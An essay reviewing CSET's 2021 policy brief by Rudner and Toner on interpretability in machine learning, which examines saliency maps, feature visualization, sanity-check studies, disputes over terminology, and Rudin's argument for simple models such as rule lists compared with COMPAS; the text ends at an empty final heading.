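# CSET's 2021 brief "Key Concepts in AI Safety: Interpretability in Machine Learning"

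## What the brief says and how it came to be written

Interpretability researchers try to find out why a machine learning system made a particular decision, and to build systems whose decisions are easy to follow. Many researchers use "explainability" as a synonym for interpretability. Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a computer learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

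*Key Concepts in AI Safety: Interpretability in Machine Learning*, by Tim G. J. Rudner and Helen Toner, is a six-page introduction to interpretability for policymakers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University, published it in March 2021. Rudner and Toner argued that systems in high-stakes settings must be interpretable, that existing tools did not yet make them so, and that simpler models may be the best option in the meantime.

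### The center, the authors and the series

CSET was about two years old when the brief came out. Georgetown opened it in early 2019 with a $55 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving (editor's note on Muehlhauser (2019), *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*). The founding director, Jason Matheny, said in Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than supply, and that policymakers "don't always consider the details of technology." The brief is a short technical primer without equations, which is one way to address that problem.

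Rudner wrote the brief as a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford and a non-resident fellow at CSET. He is now an assistant professor of statistical sciences at the University of Toronto and still a CSET fellow, according to CSET's page *Tim G. J. Rudner*. Toner was CSET's director of strategy and had earlier worked for Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder. She became interim executive director in September 2025, according to CSET's announcement *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, and CSET's page *Helen Toner* now lists her as executive director.

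The brief is the third of five papers that Rudner and Toner wrote under the title "Key Concepts in AI Safety." An overview, a paper on robustness, and the interpretability brief were out by March 2021, and a paper on specification followed in December 2021. The last paper, *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), came out in June 2024 and discusses systems that can recognize when they are likely to be wrong. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning* names "a policy audience" as its readers, and the interpretability brief is clearly meant for the same people.

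In the overview, CSET divides the problems of AI safety, meaning technical research on preventing unintended behavior, into robustness, specification and assurance. Robustness means that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. A self-driving car that learned on the streets of San Francisco and then meets snow in Boston poses a robustness problem. Specification means that the system does what its designers intended, which is hard to ensure when nobody can express that intention in precise mathematical terms. Assurance means that human operators can easily analyze and understand the system, and interpretability is a way to achieve this. In CSET's *AI Accidents* (2021), Toner and her colleague Zachary Arnold credit the scheme to Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at the AI company DeepMind.

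### Why the authors want decisions explained

Rudner and Toner begin by describing how companies and public bodies were using machine learning to score credit, diagnose patients, screen job applicants and drive cars, with less and less human supervision, while the systems grew harder to analyze. They give little evidence for this, as one would expect in a primer. An endnote cites press reports on a fatal Tesla crash and on police use of facial recognition, as well as an experiment on interpretability.

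The argument depends most on its next step, which is about accountability. Laws and institutions are built on the assumption that someone can ask how a decision was made and judge the answer against a standard. The brief's examples are a job candidate who sues for discrimination, a bank customer who asks about a low credit limit, and a soldier who has to account for his actions before a court-martial. If a machine learning system made the decision and nobody can explain how, there is little to judge. Rudner and Toner conclude that these systems must be interpretable before they can safely enter existing institutions.

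That "must" depends on their unstated premise that no other check would do, which isn't obvious. A court hearing a discrimination case could compare the system's rejection rates for equally qualified men and women without seeing the model's inner workings.

Arnold and Toner supplied part of the missing premise a few months later. Engineers validate many older automated systems by exhaustive testing or mathematical analysis. Modern AI systems perform millions or billions of calculations behind every action, so nobody can test all the possibilities. Checking a sample of decisions shows how a system behaves on average but not in extreme cases. If people knew why a system acts as it does, they could anticipate its behavior in untested situations. In one of their invented scenarios, software that directs New York's ambulances suddenly sends them all to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers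 notice but do nothing, because the system's odd choices have always worked out before. The limits of testing are a good reason to want interpretability where a rare failure can kill people, but a weaker reason in the case of the bank customer, whose complaint concerns an ordinary decision.

### Two systems that people can read

Before turning to deep neural networks, Rudner and Toner describe two automated systems that don't raise the problem. One is an airplane autopilot that follows if-then rules written by people. If the nose drops, the autopilot lifts it, and if the plane banks left, the autopilot rolls it a little to the right. Real autopilots have more complicated rules, but an engineer can still look back over a flight and work out which condition triggered which response.

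The other is a linear model, one of the simplest kinds of model that machine learning produces. A model here is a mathematical description of how outputs depend on inputs. Training sets the numbers in that description, which are called parameters. CSET explains in the paper on robustness that training is the process in which a learning algorithm updates the model with more data. A linear model multiplies each input by one parameter and adds up the results.

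Rudner and Toner's example predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling. They give no figures, so suppose that training produced these:

salary = 10,000 + 500 × age + 3,000 × years of schooling

For a 40-year-old with 16 years of schooling, the model predicts 10,000 + 20,000 + 48,000 = 78,000. Anyone can see how it works. Each year of schooling adds 3,000 to the prediction, whatever the person's age, and each year of age adds 500.

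Rudner and Toner add that if the parameter for age is much higher than the one for schooling, the model is treating age as the more important determinant of salary. This needs correcting, because importance also depends on how much each variable varies. By their reasoning, schooling would count six times as much as age in the formula above, but people differ in age far more than in schooling. If age typically varies by 12 years and schooling by 2, a typical difference in age shifts the prediction by 12 × 500 = 6,000 and a typical difference in schooling shifts it by 2 × 3,000 = 6,000, so the two matter equally.

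A change of units can even reverse the ranking. If age is measured in decades, its parameter becomes 5,000, larger than the 3,000 for schooling, although every prediction stays the same. Raw parameters indicate relative importance only when the variables are on comparable scales, so statisticians often divide each variable by its typical spread before fitting a model. This mistake does little harm to the brief's larger point, since each parameter still has a fixed meaning that can be stated in a sentence. But even here the reader has to know something about the data as well as the formula.

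### What changes in a deep network

A deep neural network is a model made of many layers of simple units. Each unit typically multiplies numbers from the layer before by parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the total and passes the result on. Rudner and Toner point out that such a network has far more parameters than a linear model, and that these connect with inputs and with one another in complex ways instead of each tying one input directly to the outcome.

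A single unit is enough to show the effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it adds a person's age to twice their years of schooling and subtracts 60, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The predicted salary is 30,000 plus 1,500 times that output. For the 40-year-old with 16 years of schooling, the unit outputs 40 + 32 − 60 = 12, so the prediction is 48,000, and another year of schooling would add 3,000. For a 25-year-old with the same schooling, the total is −3, so the unit outputs zero, the prediction is 30,000, and another year of schooling would add nothing.

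The schooling parameter has no single meaning, because what it means depends on the person's age and on the other parameters. In a working network, the result would feed into further layers, each with many such units, and the meanings of the millions or billions of parameters would all depend on other values in the same way. This complexity also lets networks represent patterns that simpler models cannot. Rudner and Toner credit it with helping computers tackle image recognition, autonomous driving and the game of Go, which people once thought were beyond them.

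It also explains their objection to the phrase "black box," which they call "not quite right." Researchers understand the mathematical operations well, and anyone who has the model can look at every parameter in it. But it is hard to connect those numbers with concepts people care about, for instance to explain why a model mistook a cat for a dog. Doing so means finding out which features of the input, such as part of an image or a sequence of words, affect the prediction, and why the model associates those features with it.

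The point is useful because it locates the problem in understanding rather than access, but it holds only for people who have the model. If a bank keeps its model's parameters private, a customer can't inspect them at all. The phrase "black box" has also proved hard to drop. Toner, who co-wrote the brief, used it with Arnold as a name for the interpretability problem that same year.

### The tools and the closing advice

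Rudner and Toner describe two kinds of tools that researchers had been developing to make neural networks easier to understand. Saliency maps mark the parts of an image that contributed most to its classification, such as a German shepherd's muzzle. Other methods visualize what the components of a network respond to, from lines in the early layers of an image classifier to objects in the later ones. They judge that each method typically explains only part of a system. The results are fallible, need human supervision and apply in only a few areas. Researchers also use key terms so loosely that progress is hard to measure.

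How far the tools fall short depends on the standard, and Rudner and Toner raise that standard partway through the brief. They write that fully understanding a system requires knowing how the data and the learning algorithm affected its training, whether training under other conditions could have produced a different model, and how all of this affects its predictions. The bank customer from their introduction only wants to know why her limit is low. A tool could give her a truthful answer without providing full understanding, so the claim that the tools "fall short" may be right about full understanding and still leave open whether institutions could get the explanations they need.

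"Key Concepts in AI Safety: Interpretability in Machine Learning" says that interpretability research, if it succeeds, would bring large benefits by helping people foresee how systems might fail, letting auditors check compliance, and reducing the number of biased models put into use. But the brief says it is unclear when, "or even if," anyone will be able to deploy truly interpretable deep learning systems. Until then, it suggests, the best option may be to stick with simpler models "whenever possible," citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in support.

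This is the only practical advice in the brief, which proposes no law or regulation. That fits CSET's stated role. According to its *Funding Policy*, CSET gives policymakers data and analysis and does not advocate for policies, though its researchers may assess which actions would promote security. The advice is also limited by the phrase "whenever possible." By Rudner and Toner's account, autonomous driving was out of reach before deep networks, so the advice gives little guidance there, in one of the four areas they began with. It is more useful in credit scoring, where a simple model could at least be considered.

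### Measuring the field

Toner returned to the subject in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), which tried to measure how much research of this kind existed and where it came from. Toner and Acharya used CSET's Map of Science, which groups publications into clusters based on citations between them. For interpretability, they searched for "transparency" and words beginning "interpretab" or "explainab." They used other keywords for robustness and for reward learning, a line of work related to specification. They kept the 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They narrowed these to 13 by reading the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each, then to eight by checking a random sample of titles and abstracts from the 13. The final eight clusters contained 15,197 papers.

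Two of the eight clusters concerned interpretability. The larger had 3,521 papers on various techniques for making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand. The smaller had 1,483 papers on extracting decision rules from neural networks, which is an attempt to turn a network into something like the rule-based autopilot. Toner and Acharya judged about 86 percent of the larger cluster and 79 percent of the smaller one relevant, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way. That implies roughly 4,200 relevant papers, or about 0.2 percent of the 1.9 million in AI clusters generally.

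The count is probably low, because Toner and Acharya left out a cluster on language processing that included some work on how networks represent language. They call their decisions about what counts as interpretability "far more of a judgment call" than those about robustness.

Interpretability research output grew rapidly in the second half of the 2010s. The United States produced the most, with the European Union a close second and China much further behind. Toner and Acharya suggest that European privacy law may partly explain the EU's high output. Some lawyers read provisions of the 2016 General Data Protection Regulation as creating a right to an explanation, and the prospect of a legal duty may have pushed European researchers toward the topic. Toner and Acharya do not test this idea, and their own data give some reason to doubt it, since the EU also came second to the United States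 in reward learning, where no such right is at stake.

CSET was still directing readers to the series in 2023. On July 21 of that year, the White House announced voluntary commitments on safety, security and transparency from seven AI companies. The same day, *Making AI (more) Safe, Secure, and Transparent* (Baker, 2023) listed the series' overview paper among the CSET research that gave context to the announcement. Baker was writing for CSET, so the list is evidence of how the center used its own work, not of any influence on the commitments.

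## Whether the tools the brief describes explain what a model does

Rudner and Toner assess saliency maps and feature visualization in about a page, without explaining how either tool works. Their assessment is easier to judge after seeing the mathematics, which is short. Both techniques appear in Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), the source of the saliency maps printed in the brief.

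### The mathematics of a saliency map

An image classifier computes a score for every class it knows, such as "dog" or "sailboat," and chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose for a moment that the dog score came from a linear model, like the one for salaries:

S(I) = w·I + b

Here, I is the list of pixel values, w holds one parameter for each pixel, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each pixel value by its parameter and adding the results, as in the salary formula. The further a pixel's parameter is from zero, the more that pixel influences the score.

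A deep network's score is not linear. But close to any particular image I₀ it behaves almost as if it were, in the way that a short stretch of a curve looks straight. So Simonyan and colleagues use an approximation:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, for images I close to I₀

Now w is the gradient of the score at I₀. For each pixel, it gives how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. A computer gets all these numbers from a single backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation used in training. The map shades each pixel by the size of its gradient and ignores the sign. In a color photo, each pixel has three gradients, for red, green and blue, and the map uses the largest.

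A bright spot therefore means that the score is sensitive to that part of the image. Rudner and Toner describe it as a part that contributes to the classification, which is slightly different. Even in a linear model, a pixel with a large parameter and a value of zero adds nothing to the score but shows up brightly on the map. The map also drops the sign, so it doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would make "dog" more or less likely.

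Still, Simonyan and colleagues had good evidence that the maps carry information. They trained a network on 1.2 million photos whose labels gave the main object but not its position, and used its saliency maps to find the objects. They counted the brightest 5 percent of pixels as object and the dimmest 30 percent as background, and a program that groups similar colors assigned the rest. With five guesses per photo, the method failed on 46.4 percent of the test images in a 2013 contest. The team's entry from the year before failed on 50.0 percent, even though it had learned from photos with the objects' positions marked. The 2013 winner, which had also learned from photos with marked positions, failed on 29.9 percent.

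Finding an object is different from explaining a decision, though. In one of the brief's examples, the network recognizes a sailboat partly by the ocean around it. A correct explanation would mark the ocean, which would be a mistake in a contest to locate boats.

The ocean example also shows that the maps can reveal flaws that an accuracy figure alone would not. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduces a similar case. LIME, a tool that fits a small linear model to a larger model's behavior around one input, showed that a classifier had mistaken a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. A developer who learns this can look for the same flaw elsewhere.

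Rudner and Toner are right that these tools need human supervision, because someone has to know that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf. That is a minor problem for a developer looking for bugs, but a more serious one for a company that wants to check thousands of decisions a day. Rudner and Toner's further claim that existing methods apply only to "a small subset of application areas" seems too harsh. Broniatowski also shows LIME marking the words that led a classifier to file a paragraph under atheism rather than Christianity, and the gradient calculation works for any network whose output changes smoothly enough with its inputs.

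### Small changes and large ones

The approximation holds only near the image in question, and this can hide what matters most. Take a score with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

S = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

x₁ could represent the visibility of a dog's muzzle and x₂ the visibility of its ears. When both are fully visible, x₁ = x₂ = 1, so 1 − x₁ − x₂ = −1. The maximum of 0 and −1 is 0, so the score is 1. If either input falls slightly, say to 0.9, the expression is still negative and the score is still 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, and a saliency map would be blank.

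But the score depends entirely on these two inputs. Setting both to zero raises the maximum to 1, so the score drops from 1 to 0. Removing only one wouldn't reveal this either, because the other is enough to keep the score at 1 (1 − 1 − 0 = 0).

Rudner and Toner object that saliency maps do not help people understand what might have led to a different outcome. A gradient does show how tiny changes to the input would affect the output, but people who challenge a decision usually have larger changes in mind. For example, a rejected applicant wants to know whether another two years in a job would have changed the decision, and the gradient at her present situation may be zero even if the answer is yes.

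The zero gradients come from this particular way of drawing the map. Anyone who can run the model can also blank out part of an image and see how the score changes. Two papers by Ruth Fong and colleagues, cited in the brief's endnote on saliency maps, describe methods based on such alterations. These methods can identify the muzzle and the ears if they remove both together. But the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of features, so a method has to search selectively and may miss some.

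Lipton (2018) also warns, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, that a saliency map explains the model at only one input, and that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map. A handful of maps is therefore a poor basis for generalizing about the whole model. This is probably the clearest sense in which the tool gives "one angle," as Rudner and Toner put it.

### Whether the map depends on the model

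A map can also look convincing and have little to do with the model. Software that traces the edges in a photo will outline a dog neatly without using a classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked whether some popular methods were doing much the same thing. Rudner and Toner cite this paper in an endnote but do not report its findings.

In the first of two tests, the researchers took a trained network and replaced its parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input. They compared the map at each stage with the original. A fully randomized network has lost everything it learned, so a map that barely changes can't show what the network learned. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network, which could then only memorize wrong answers.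 They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from activity in a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation is the gradient method, except that on the backward pass it sets negative values to zero at every unit that outputs zero for negative totals. This makes the pictures cleaner but apparently less dependent on what the network has learned.

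The saliency maps printed in the brief use plain gradients, a method that passed. But passing shows only that a map depends on the model. The map can still explain the decision poorly, as the muzzle and ears show.

Adebayo and colleagues corrected the paper in 2020. In the version the brief cites, they had reported that Guided Backpropagation's maps did not change at all when the network's parameters were randomized. The maps don't depend on the parameters of the higher layers, but they do change when the lower layers are randomized too. The map from a completely random network still looked a lot like the input image, and the researchers said their findings stood.

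Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised a stronger challenge in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, arguing that the choice of images had biased the test. In a standard set of handwritten digits, each picture contains only a digit. A good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may well highlight it too, because there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps would then match even if the method worked perfectly.

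To get around this, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew the right answer. In one, they combined digits with random shapes and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape, each to 99 percent accuracy. In another, they put two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name whichever object belonged to a chosen group, in this case the espresso. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the answer and gave visibly different maps for a random network. This version of the test gave no reason to prefer one method to the other.

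This shows that ruling out Guided Backpropagation altogether was premature. It doesn't quite justify using the method every day, because on an ordinary photo with one object in the middle, the method's map may look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything, and a user with only that map can't tell which is the case. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they worry that the test, done carefully, is too easy to pass to help much in choosing between methods. Later work on the test includes *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* by Binder and colleagues (2023) and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024).

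### Pictures that excite part of a network

A saliency map starts from a photo and asks which pixels matter. Feature visualization has no photo to start from. It looks for an image that would excite some part of the network as much as possible. Simonyan and colleagues did this for whole classes, by looking for the image I that maximizes

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

The first term is the class score. In the second, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how heavily the method penalizes extreme values. The computer starts with a blank image, works out how changing each pixel would change the total, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the total, and repeats. Training instead holds the images fixed and adjusts the parameters.

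If the score is linear, w·I, the total peaks where w − 2λI = 0, which means I = w/(2λ). The resulting image is a scaled copy of the parameters. Without the penalty there would be no best image, since the score would keep growing as the pixels became more extreme. In a deep network the score can have many separate peaks, and the procedure climbs one that it can reach from the starting image. It may therefore produce a picture of only one of two unlike things that a unit responds to.

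The brief's pictures of network layers come from *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert. Their version of the technique starts from random noise and adjusts the image to raise the activity of units inside the network, with constraints that keep it looking fairly natural. Readers can easily believe that the striking results show what a unit detects.

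In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) tested whether synthetic feature visualizations help people predict how strongly a given part of a network will respond to other pictures. Participants who had seen the synthetic images were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so the images do convey something true about the network.

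But participants were more accurate, faster and more confident with natural photos that strongly excited the same part of the network than with synthetic images. This held in most layers, for both experts and laypeople, and whether the researchers chose the parts by hand or at random. When participants saw only one synthetic image, their accuracy fell to 65 percent. Finding suitable photos is also simpler than generating synthetic images, because a researcher only has to run a large collection through the network and keep those with the highest response.

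Rudner and Toner themselves object that such pictures do not help anyone judge whether a system is accurate, fair or reliable. That is true, but it is a lot to expect from a picture of one small part of the system. The results from Borowski and colleagues are more damaging because they concern what feature visualization is supposed to do.

### Disagreement over the words

Researchers do not agree on what "interpretable" means, which makes it harder to judge whether a tool makes a model interpretable. The brief criticizes this lack of agreement and cites Lipton, who makes the case at length. He found that researchers gave quite different reasons for wanting interpretability and often called a model interpretable without arguing for it. He wrote that such claims therefore have a "quasi-scientific character."

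Lipton distinguishes transparency from post hoc explanation. A model is transparent if people can follow how it works, which could mean that a person can step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, explain what each part means, or prove how the training procedure will behave. A post hoc explanation gives useful information about a decision without necessarily showing how the model reached it. Saliency maps are post hoc explanations, and Lipton points out that the reasons people give for their own choices are too. Such reasons can mislead. An admissions office, for example, may cite "leadership" when the real pattern is racial discrimination.

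On this account, even the brief's linear model is not automatically readable. If it had thousands of inputs, nobody could follow the calculation. A parameter's meaning can also depend on which other inputs the model includes. In Lipton's example, the parameter linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

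The month after the brief appeared, NIST published a report in which Broniatowski argues, from experimental psychology, that interpretability and explainability, which the brief treats as synonyms, are separate requirements. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation tells a person what the output means for a decision. For example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that its software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

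The distinction is useful in the brief's example of the bank customer. US credit rules require a lender that rejects an applicant to give the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it used, which is an explanation in Broniatowski's sense. The customer may care more about an interpretation, such as whether she should pay off a debt before applying again. A tool could provide good explanations but poor interpretations, or the reverse, and people also differ in how much detail they can use.

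The distinction between "interpretable" and "explainable" has not settled what the terms mean. NIST's *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (October 2021) separates them in much the same way as the brief. But Cynthia Rudin, whose work the brief cites for its closing advice, calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained to make it useful to people or to respect what they know about the subject, and reserves "explainable" for when a second model is used to explain a black box. A lawmaker who requires "explainable AI" could therefore mean any of several things.

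### How often researchers test explanations on people

Rudner returned to this problem with two colleagues, Mina Narayanan and Christian Schoeberl, in CSET's *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025). They reviewed research on recommendation systems, which often come with explanations, such as a note that a film resembles one the viewer liked. They found that the papers still described explainability and interpretability in varying ways and did not clearly distinguish them.

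They also found that researchers evaluated their explanations in five ways: case studies, comparisons with other methods, adjustments to a system's settings, surveys, and operational tests. According to *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards* (Werner, 2025), 88 percent of the papers used case studies and 63 percent used comparisons, but only 19 percent used surveys and 4 percent used operational tests. Many papers combined approaches, so the shares total more than 100 percent. Case studies and comparisons mostly check whether a system does what its designers specified. Surveys and operational tests can better show whether an explanation helps people.

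CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Putting Explainable AI to the Test"* cautions that the pattern may not hold in other areas. It seems to have persisted for recommendation systems, at least. *Assessing the Quality of Data-Based Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Petraitytė and Slotkienė, 2026) reviewed research from 2021 to 2026 and again found a heavy reliance on methods that test the system.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research literature. They searched these for phrases that suggest tests on people, such as "human evaluation" or "user interview," and read the 253 papers that matched. Sixteen were off topic, and 128 of the rest had tested their explanations on people, or 0.7 percent of the 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, in *Study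 finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, that she had expected 30 or 40 percent.

The true share is almost certainly higher. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed papers that described their experiments only in the main text. The list of phrases also left out "user study," a very common name for these experiments. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, which are counted as untested in the 0.7 percent figure. Suh and colleagues allow for a large error, noting that even ten times as many tests would bring the share to only 7 percent.

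Smaller reviews give a better idea of how many papers evaluate explanations with users. Suh and colleagues cite a review by Meike Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five did so. This is close to the 19 percent for surveys in the CSET review, although the two cover different kinds of papers. I estimate from these numbers that the share is far above 1 percent and well below half.

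Some papers have a good reason for not testing their explanations. If a researcher uses an explanation to discover a scientific principle, experts can check the principle directly. An untested explanation may also still be a good one. But the existing tests are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and others on college students standing in for doctors or pilots. Many only asked participants whether they found the system explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one.

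Questions like these can lead people to choose the wrong tool. Yona and Greenfeld note that Guided Backpropagation makes more attractive maps than plain gradients, so people who choose by appearance would probably pick the method that failed the original randomization test. Borowski and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants to predict what the network would do and checking their answers.

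## Whether high-stakes decisions should be left to simpler models

The brief advises using simpler models where possible. The advantage is that a model people can read directly needs no separate explanation, so nobody has to check whether the explanation is true. Rudner and Toner cite Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which goes further. Rudin suggests that lawmakers could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggests a milder rule, which would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

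### Explanations that misdescribe the model

The explanations Rudin has in mind usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If the simpler model's output matches the original's 90 percent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which.

A model that closely imitates another may still rely on different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS does not appear to be linear, and race is correlated with both age and criminal history in the data. The linear model could therefore have used race to compensate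 for its poor fit. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through those correlations.

This is a good argument against trusting a summary of a whole model, but it is weaker against explaining a single decision. "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified" can be exactly true of a black box, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, and that such statements leave out facts not in the database. Both problems make the statement less useful, but it can still be true.

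### Three rules against 130 questions

Rudin's best-known example of a simple model predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years of release:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

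A 22-year-old with two prior offenses meets the second condition, so the model predicts an arrest. For a 30-year-old with the same record, it predicts none. The list looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it by searching for the rule list that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here, λ is the penalty for each rule. At λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point to be worth adding. A three-rule list with an error of 33.5 percent scores 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.35, so a ten-rule list would need an error below 30 percent to beat it. CORELS can prove that no other list built from the same candidate conditions scores better, because it eliminates large groups of lists without trying each one.

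Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared the method with COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. They divided the data into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. On average, the rule lists were right 66.5 percent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 percent. Accuracy varied by almost two percentage points between rounds, so the two effectively tied. The lists also differed slightly from round to round, so 66.5 percent is the method's average accuracy, not necessarily that of the list above.

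COMPAS requires answers to more than 130 questions, while the rule list requires only age, sex and the number of prior offenses. If clerks mistype 1 percent of the COMPAS answers, about 73 percent of forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

The rule list is no fairer than COMPAS. Both wrongly predict arrest more often for Black people than for white people. Angelino and colleagues point out that Black people in the data tended to be younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white people. With the rule list, a court can at least see where the difference comes from. A judge can also see that the list counts every 19-year-old man as a risk, whatever his record, and reject that rule.

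The COMPAS example supports the brief less directly than it seems to, because COMPAS is secret but may not be very complicated. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Angelino and colleagues' comparison of rule lists with eight other methods is a better test of whether complexity improves accuracy. The eight included random forests, which combine many decision trees, but no deep networks. None was significantly more accurate than the rule lists.

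The comparison also measured accuracy at a single cutoff. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counted as a prediction of arrest. Two tools can be equally accurate at that cutoff but differ in how well they separate a 6 from a 9, which may matter to a judge.

### Why there may be a simple model to find

Rudin has a general argument for why such ties should be common. Suppose half the defendants in a group each have a 60 percent chance of arrest and the other half each have an 80 percent chance. Predicting an arrest for everyone is right 70 percent of the time. A model given each person's exact risk would make the same predictions, so it would be no more accurate. When chance plays a large part in the outcome, many different models come close to the best achievable accuracy.

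Rudin calls these near-best models the Rashomon set, after the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the existence of many equally good models. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin (2025) adds in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noise makes complicated models do worse on new data, which pushes analysts toward simpler ones anyway.

The argument suggests that a simple model is likely to exist but doesn't guarantee it. It also depends on simple models being able to closely approximate complicated ones, which seems not to hold for images. Networks trained from different random starting points often classify photos about equally well, but all of them are complicated. Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems and grants that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language. Classifying photos involves little chance, since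 a photo of a chair always shows a chair, so a more complex model can keep improving.

Rudin's idea of a simple model is broader than the brief's salary formula. It includes generalized additive models, which replace the fixed amount per year of age with a curve. The predicted salary could then rise until age 50 and level off, and a single graph would still show the effect of age. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he was comparing complex models with linear ones and with decision trees that a 1984 program built one split at a time.

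Credit scoring, one of the brief's examples, fits her account well. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition and asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. But *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that a single decision tree matches the accuracy of black boxes on the competition's data.

Results on other tabular datasets are more mixed. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven classification tasks, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. The better of a decision tree and logistic regression (a linear model adapted for classification) scored 0.015 to 0.042 below the best black-box model on five tasks, and 0.098 and 0.190 below it on the other two. A decision tree can also grow too large for anyone to follow, so even a small gap doesn't prove that a readable model would perform well enough.

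Additive models may close some of these gaps. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that explainable boosting machines, a modern kind of additive model, are competitive with leading black boxes, though the benchmark comes from the documentation of the software that implements them. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities. In yes-or-no classification, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in predicting which method would perform best on it. Lending and hiring decisions are often yes-or-no, so an organization that wants a simple model for them should expect to try several.

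Simpler models can have benefits that don't show up when methods are compared on fixed data. When Rudin's team predicted electrical failures under New York's streets, the methods differed by at most 1 percent in accuracy. But engineers could read the simpler models and point out mistakes in the data, some of which dated from the 1890s. Correcting those mistakes improved the predictions much more than changing the method did.

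For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a photo with parts of training photos, and label a bird a sparrow because its head and throat resemble a sparrow's. She reports that they are about as accurate as ordinary networks. These comparisons determine the answer, unlike a saliency map, which is drawn afterward. But a deep network still determines which parts count as similar, and that step is as hard to interpret as before. Researchers have also tried to build interpretable language models.

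### Relying on tests instead

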